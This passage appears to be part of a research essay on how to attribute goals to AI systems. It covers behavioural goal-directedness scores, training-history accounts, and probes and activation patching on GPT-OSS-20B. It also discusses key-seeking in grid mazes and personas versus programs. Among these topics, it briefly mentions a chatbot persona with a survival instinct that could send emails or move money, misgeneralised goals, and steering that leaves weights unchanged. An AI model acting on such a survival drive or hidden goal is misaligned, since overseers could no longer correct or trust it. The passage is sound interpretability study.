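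A second experiment enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and used the optimal policy each time. The score for the grid's reward fell as the task became easier, since many policies do well at an easy task and success is therefore weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares alone, although the reward was for reaching any goal square.

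We can apply the measure to simple versions of the classifier and the explorer. Suppose the classifier chooses the correct label from 1,000 options for 90 per cent of images. Suppose the explorer always enters whichever of two rooms it has visited less, which is room A half the time.

| System | Proposed goal | Improvement on a guess, per choice (nats) | Highest possible (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
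| Image classifier | Give the correct label | 5.89 | 6.91 |
| Agent at the junction | Go right | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Explorer | Be in room A | 0 | 0.69 |
| Explorer | Be in the less visited room | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The explorer gets a perfect score or zero, depending on whether the proposed goal refers to its past visits. The classifier's score is high because a random guess among 1,000 labels is rarely right. A standard based only on prediction gives us no reason to treat the classifier differently from the other two systems, though we may reasonably doubt that it is trying to do anything. The standard does rule out some goals for the classifier. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for anything that a system's outputs can't affect, so if nobody acts on the labels, the classifier can't have the goal of protecting pandas.

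The choice of what to measure matters just as much for a language model. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the utility function can refer to the policy's own actions, because the function can reward exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text that it writes. An observer has to propose an outcome that the text might bring about, and may overlook the outcome that the model's behaviour is actually directed towards.

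Another of their theorems limits how precisely we can state a goal. If an agent can affect a distant result only through an intermediate one, it will score at least as high for the intermediate result as for the distant one. An agent that works towards something next week must therefore also appear to work towards something tomorrow. We can use the measure to detect goal-directed behaviour before the final result occurs, but not to determine whether tomorrow's result is a means or an end.

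The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" predicted the agent's route equally well.

### Training history

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that a system's history determines whether it has goals. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. A bird that learns to eat red pellets has an internal state that occurs when they are in view, and learning connects this state to pecking because of that correlation. For Dretske, this makes the pecking an action, governed by something like a belief that the pellets are there.

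Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, would also count as an agent. A pattern of activity in the network occurs when the image shows a panda, and training connects this pattern to the label "panda" because the two go together. According to Butlin, AlexNet pursues no goal and, like a heart, has a function without being an agent.

He proposes that learning must also be sensitive to what outputs lead to. AlexNet's training compares each label with the correct one, and the label has no effect on which image comes next. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games in 2015, is different because its actions change what appears on the screen. Suppose opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room where the next action earns 10. DQN first learns that the action in the room is worth 10. The next time it opens the door, the error in its estimate for doing so is

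0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9,

with a discount factor of 0.9, so training raises that estimate too. The system comes to open the door because of what follows.

On this account, systems trained by reinforcement learning generally have goals and systems trained on correct answers don't. The novelty explorer has a goal if it learns by reinforcement, since a reward can come from visit counts as easily as from a game. But some systems that researchers usually class as reinforcement learning do not qualify. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best isn't an agent, because its choices never change the situation it faces. A program that finds the best route with a map its programmer supplied isn't an agent either, because it learns nothing. An empowerment agent that only calculates with a model its designer gave it would be excluded for the same reason.

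Developers could record everything that DQN does in a game and train a second network to give the same responses. Butlin says that the copy has no goals, even if it plays identically, because its training was sensitive only to whether each response matched DQN's. Surprisingly, this implies that if the two networks happened to end up with the same weights, only DQN would have goals, even though both would behave identically in every future game.

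Butlin accepts this, which makes sense because he wants to explain where standards of success come from. The position is much less useful for predicting what a system will do. On his account, the CoinRun agent presumably has the goal of getting reward, and fails by its own standard whenever it runs past the coin, but anyone predicting its next move should still expect it to head for the end of the level. Butlin says that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act purposefully rather than from habit.

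A language model trained both to predict text and through rewards is harder to classify. Butlin argues that learning to predict text doesn't produce an agent, because the network's predictions don't affect the text it sees next. He mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further with rewards for responses that people liked, but he doesn't say whether it is an agent.

Butlin's criteria could support either answer. If each word is a separate output, then earlier words affect the input for later ones and the reward covers the whole response, so training favours words for what they lead to. If the whole response is one output, the episode ends as soon as the reward arrives, and the model is much like the program with the slot machines. Butlin counts whole sentences as the outputs of a translation system, which suggests that the whole response should count as one output.

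This difficulty disappears when developers reward a model for completing long programming tasks. The model runs a command, reads the result and chooses another command, so its outputs change its inputs however we divide them up. But the rewards explain only part of what it does. Its grammar comes mostly from predicting text, while a habit of testing code before submitting it may come from the rewards. Butlin defines an agent by its actions, and actions by how training produced them, so only some of the model's outputs would count as actions.

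### Internal workings

If researchers could find a goal inside a network, they would not need to rely on the network's history or on a score for its behaviour. One way to look for a goal is to train a probe, a small separate model trained to read some piece of information from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test whether it does with activation patching, in which they overwrite part of the internal activity with values from a different run and see whether the output changes.

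*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model saw a text map of a grid with walls and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. A probe could reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity just before the model began to reason. The probe identified up to 75.7 per cent of squares correctly on 11-by-11 grids, and its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two steps on average.

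The map might explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent on average would have been right on the reconstructed one. We would expect this from a model that pursues its goal using an inaccurate map. But the figure was highest, at 88.4 per cent, on fairly open grids, where several moves are often equally good. In full mazes, where usually only one of the four moves is right, it was 37.4 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent that random moves would achieve.

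Another probe was used to look for plans by predicting the model's next ten moves at once. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7.3 per cent of the time, which is low but well above the roughly 0.1 per cent expected from guessing.

The patching results were weaker. Arghal and colleagues made a second version of the grid with the agent or the goal moved, and copied activity from one run to the other. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. Arghal and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. A map spread over many layers could also survive an edit to one of them. But until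 someone finds an edit to the map that redirects the model, the network may hold the map without using it to choose its moves.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar gap between reading and editing. A probe of the activity near the end of a model's reasoning could predict fairly well how settled the model was on an action. Deleting one component of a layer changed the action in up to 29.2 per cent of cases, but this disrupted the model rather than steering it towards a particular action. The paper concludes that none of the edits tested could reliably control the action, but that this doesn't show the activity is irrelevant.

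*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) provides better evidence. The researchers trained language models to write down each state of a simple system as they worked through a series of operations, then changed the internal representation of one state without changing the written text. Suppose the text says 5 and the edit changes the internal value to 8. A model that computes from the edited value will write 10 if the next operation is "add 2" and 24 if it is "multiply by 3". An edit that merely pushed the model towards writing "10" would fail the second test. The models' answers followed the edited state and changed appropriately with the operation.

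The paper warns that other edits can change a model's behaviour without working this way. This matters for goals because researchers often steer a model by adding a pattern to its activity and then say they have changed its goal, when they may only have made certain words more likely. To show they had edited a goal, they would need the model to pursue the new target by whatever steps the situation required.

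Research on planning in ordinary text comes closer to this. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word and also affects the words before it. For example, a representation of "accountant" should make the model more likely to write "an" than "a" before it. The study found such representations, and planning increased with model size. In rhyming verse, the models kept track of what to rhyme with and when a line was about to end, but even the large ones did not choose earlier words to lead up to a planned rhyme.

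Models may also differ in where in a text they plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) cites evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme at the line break, while most open models of up to 30 billion weights seem to keep the relevant information at the last word before the break. A planned word is a very modest goal, since it lasts at most one line and concerns only the text.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) searches for "goal heads", components that carry information about the next sub-goal in a task, by copying their output from one run to another. It also separates the pattern a component matches in the earlier text from the information it retrieves there, and transplants each independently to steer a model towards a chosen sub-goal. If a transplant makes the model take steps suited to the new sub-goal, and not just name it, that is much stronger evidence that the component represents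 a goal than any probe could provide.

By this standard, even an image classifier that uses its panda pattern has no goal, because the pattern represents the input picture and not a result to bring about. The CoinRun agent is a doubtful case because its critic assigned values to situations but did not control its movements. The novelty explorer may have no internal goal either. The code that computes its reward keeps the visit counts, and the network that chooses its moves might contain nothing that corresponds to novelty.

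### New situations and changed means

Attributing a goal to a system should also help us predict what it will do when its usual route no longer works. If someone locks a door, an agent that wants what is behind it will look for a key or another way in, while one that has only learned to walk towards the door will keep walking into it. A good test changes the available means but keeps the proposed goal the same, or separates two outcomes that used to occur together and could each be the goal.

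Arghal and colleagues did both with GPT-OSS-20B. They first rotated, reflected and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. They then added keys.

| Grid | Reached the goal (%) | Picked up the key (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way and the key opens it | 100 | 100 |
| A key but no door | 98.9 | 17.0 |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4 | 67.3 |
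| The same two routes without a key | 75.5 | – |

The goal "reach the square" predicts the first result well, including the detour to fetch the key, but not the model's interest in useless keys. In the grid with a key but no door, 75 per cent of the model's wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt didn't fully suppress this. An accurate attribution would therefore include a weak attraction to keys as well as the goal in the prompt.

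Failure is harder to interpret than success. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and in denser mazes, but this doesn't show that it was less goal-directed there. An agent can also fail a test because it can't see the new route or doesn't understand the change.

Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result that an experimenter who can choose an agent's environments could in principle identify its goal from its behaviour. The result assumes that the agent maximises utility perfectly, sees everything and generalises without error. A language model is unlikely to meet these conditions, but a few well-chosen environments can still rule out many possible goals. Moving the coin ruled out "reach the coin" as the CoinRun agent's main goal, and making the end wall permeable ruled out "touch the wall".

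An experimenter can hardly apply this kind of test to the classifier. It may label new kinds of picture correctly, but labelling is all it can do, so the experimenter can't block its usual means and see whether it finds another. Suppose its labels did affect which images came next, so that a few wrong answers would bring much easier pictures. A system with the goal of labelling as many images correctly as possible would give those wrong answers, but nothing in AlexNet's training would lead it to do so.

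An explorer that seeks novelty should go to an unfamiliar room even when it has to take a new route. An explorer that keeps returning to a room that was new during training has probably learned to seek that room instead.

### The network, the persona and the program

Even good evidence of a goal in a language model does not establish what has the goal, because the same network can write as a patient teacher in one conversation and a ruthless salesman in another.

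In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. The model generates a statement that it has thought of an object, then a yes or no answer to each question, and finally the name of the object. If the user regenerates the last answer, the model may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, so it need not have chosen an object at the start. Similarly, it may be able to continue a conversation as any of several characters, with different goals, that fit what it has written so far.

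On this view, when a chatbot says that it wants to survive, the wish belongs to the character. Shanahan and his co-authors found this only slightly reassuring, because a system that plays a character with a survival instinct, and can send emails or move money, could do as much harm as a system with a real one. Their view can also be tested with the kind of internal test used in research on planning. If researchers found a representation of one particular object at the start of the game, and changing it changed the final answer, then the model would have chosen an object at the start, contrary to their view.

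Personas could also be among the subagents that Lee and colleagues combine in their model of a network. The training text came from many authors who would each continue a passage in their own way, so a network that learns to imitate them all may end up with several competing tendencies.

The mathematics does not show which subagents a given network contains. Suppose a model gives a friendly reply a probability of 0.80. Two equally weighted subagents could produce this if both gave the reply 0.80, if one gave it 0.94 and the other 0.50, or if one gave it about 0.98 and the other 0.20. Only the last pair includes a subagent that is usually hostile. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to vary the situation or find the subagents inside the network.

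A third candidate is the program that runs the model. Butlin imagines a chatbot that uses a language model to predict how a user would respond to various messages, judges the conversations that might result, and sends the message that leads to the best one. The model might only make predictions, while the program would be choosing messages for their effects. The goal would lie in how the program judges conversations. Similarly, coding tools often give a model a task, run the code it writes, report the errors and restart the model until the tests pass. The model may have no memory of the previous attempt, so the persistence comes from the program.

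Developers can also change a goal in a running system without retraining the network. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) starts with a network that learned to reach a goal square by either of two routes, then gives it a preference for one route by adding fixed numbers to its internal activity as it runs. The weights stay the same, so someone who examined only them would not detect the intervention.

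An experimenter can narrow down where a goal lies by changing one part at a time. If a tendency persists when the same network plays very different characters, it probably belongs to the network. The attraction to keys may be an example, since the prompt contained no instruction to seek them. If the tendency appears whenever a certain character does, even in other networks, it is better attributed to the character. If it survives replacing the network but disappears when the experimenter rewrites the loop around the network, it belongs to the program. Often the goal will depend on a combination of these parts. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, heads for the goal square because a prompt names the square and the network has learned to follow prompts.

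### What to record

To check or use a claim that a model has a goal, a reader needs to know what the goal is, in what context it appears, how long it lasts and what evidence supports it. "The model wants X" gives only the first of these. The context should include the prompt, the persona and the program, since changing any of them may change the goal.

| | CoinRun agent | GPT-OSS-20B in the grid |
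|---|---|---|
| Content | Move right, past obstacles | Reach the goal square, with a weak attraction to keys |
| Context | CoinRun levels, including ones with the coin moved | Text maps of small grids, with a prompt that names the goal |
| Duration | As long as the weights stay fixed | For the goal square, as long as the prompt asks for it; for keys, unknown |
| Evidence | It ran past coins and through a permeable end wall | It fetched a key when it needed one; probes found a rough map and short plans, but single-layer edits did not redirect it |

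Duration matters especially when attributing a goal to the novelty explorer, because its interest in any one room may last only a few visits, while its preference for unfamiliar rooms lasts as long as it can tell which rooms are unfamiliar. A record that gave its goal as "room A" would be correct only for the first few visits.
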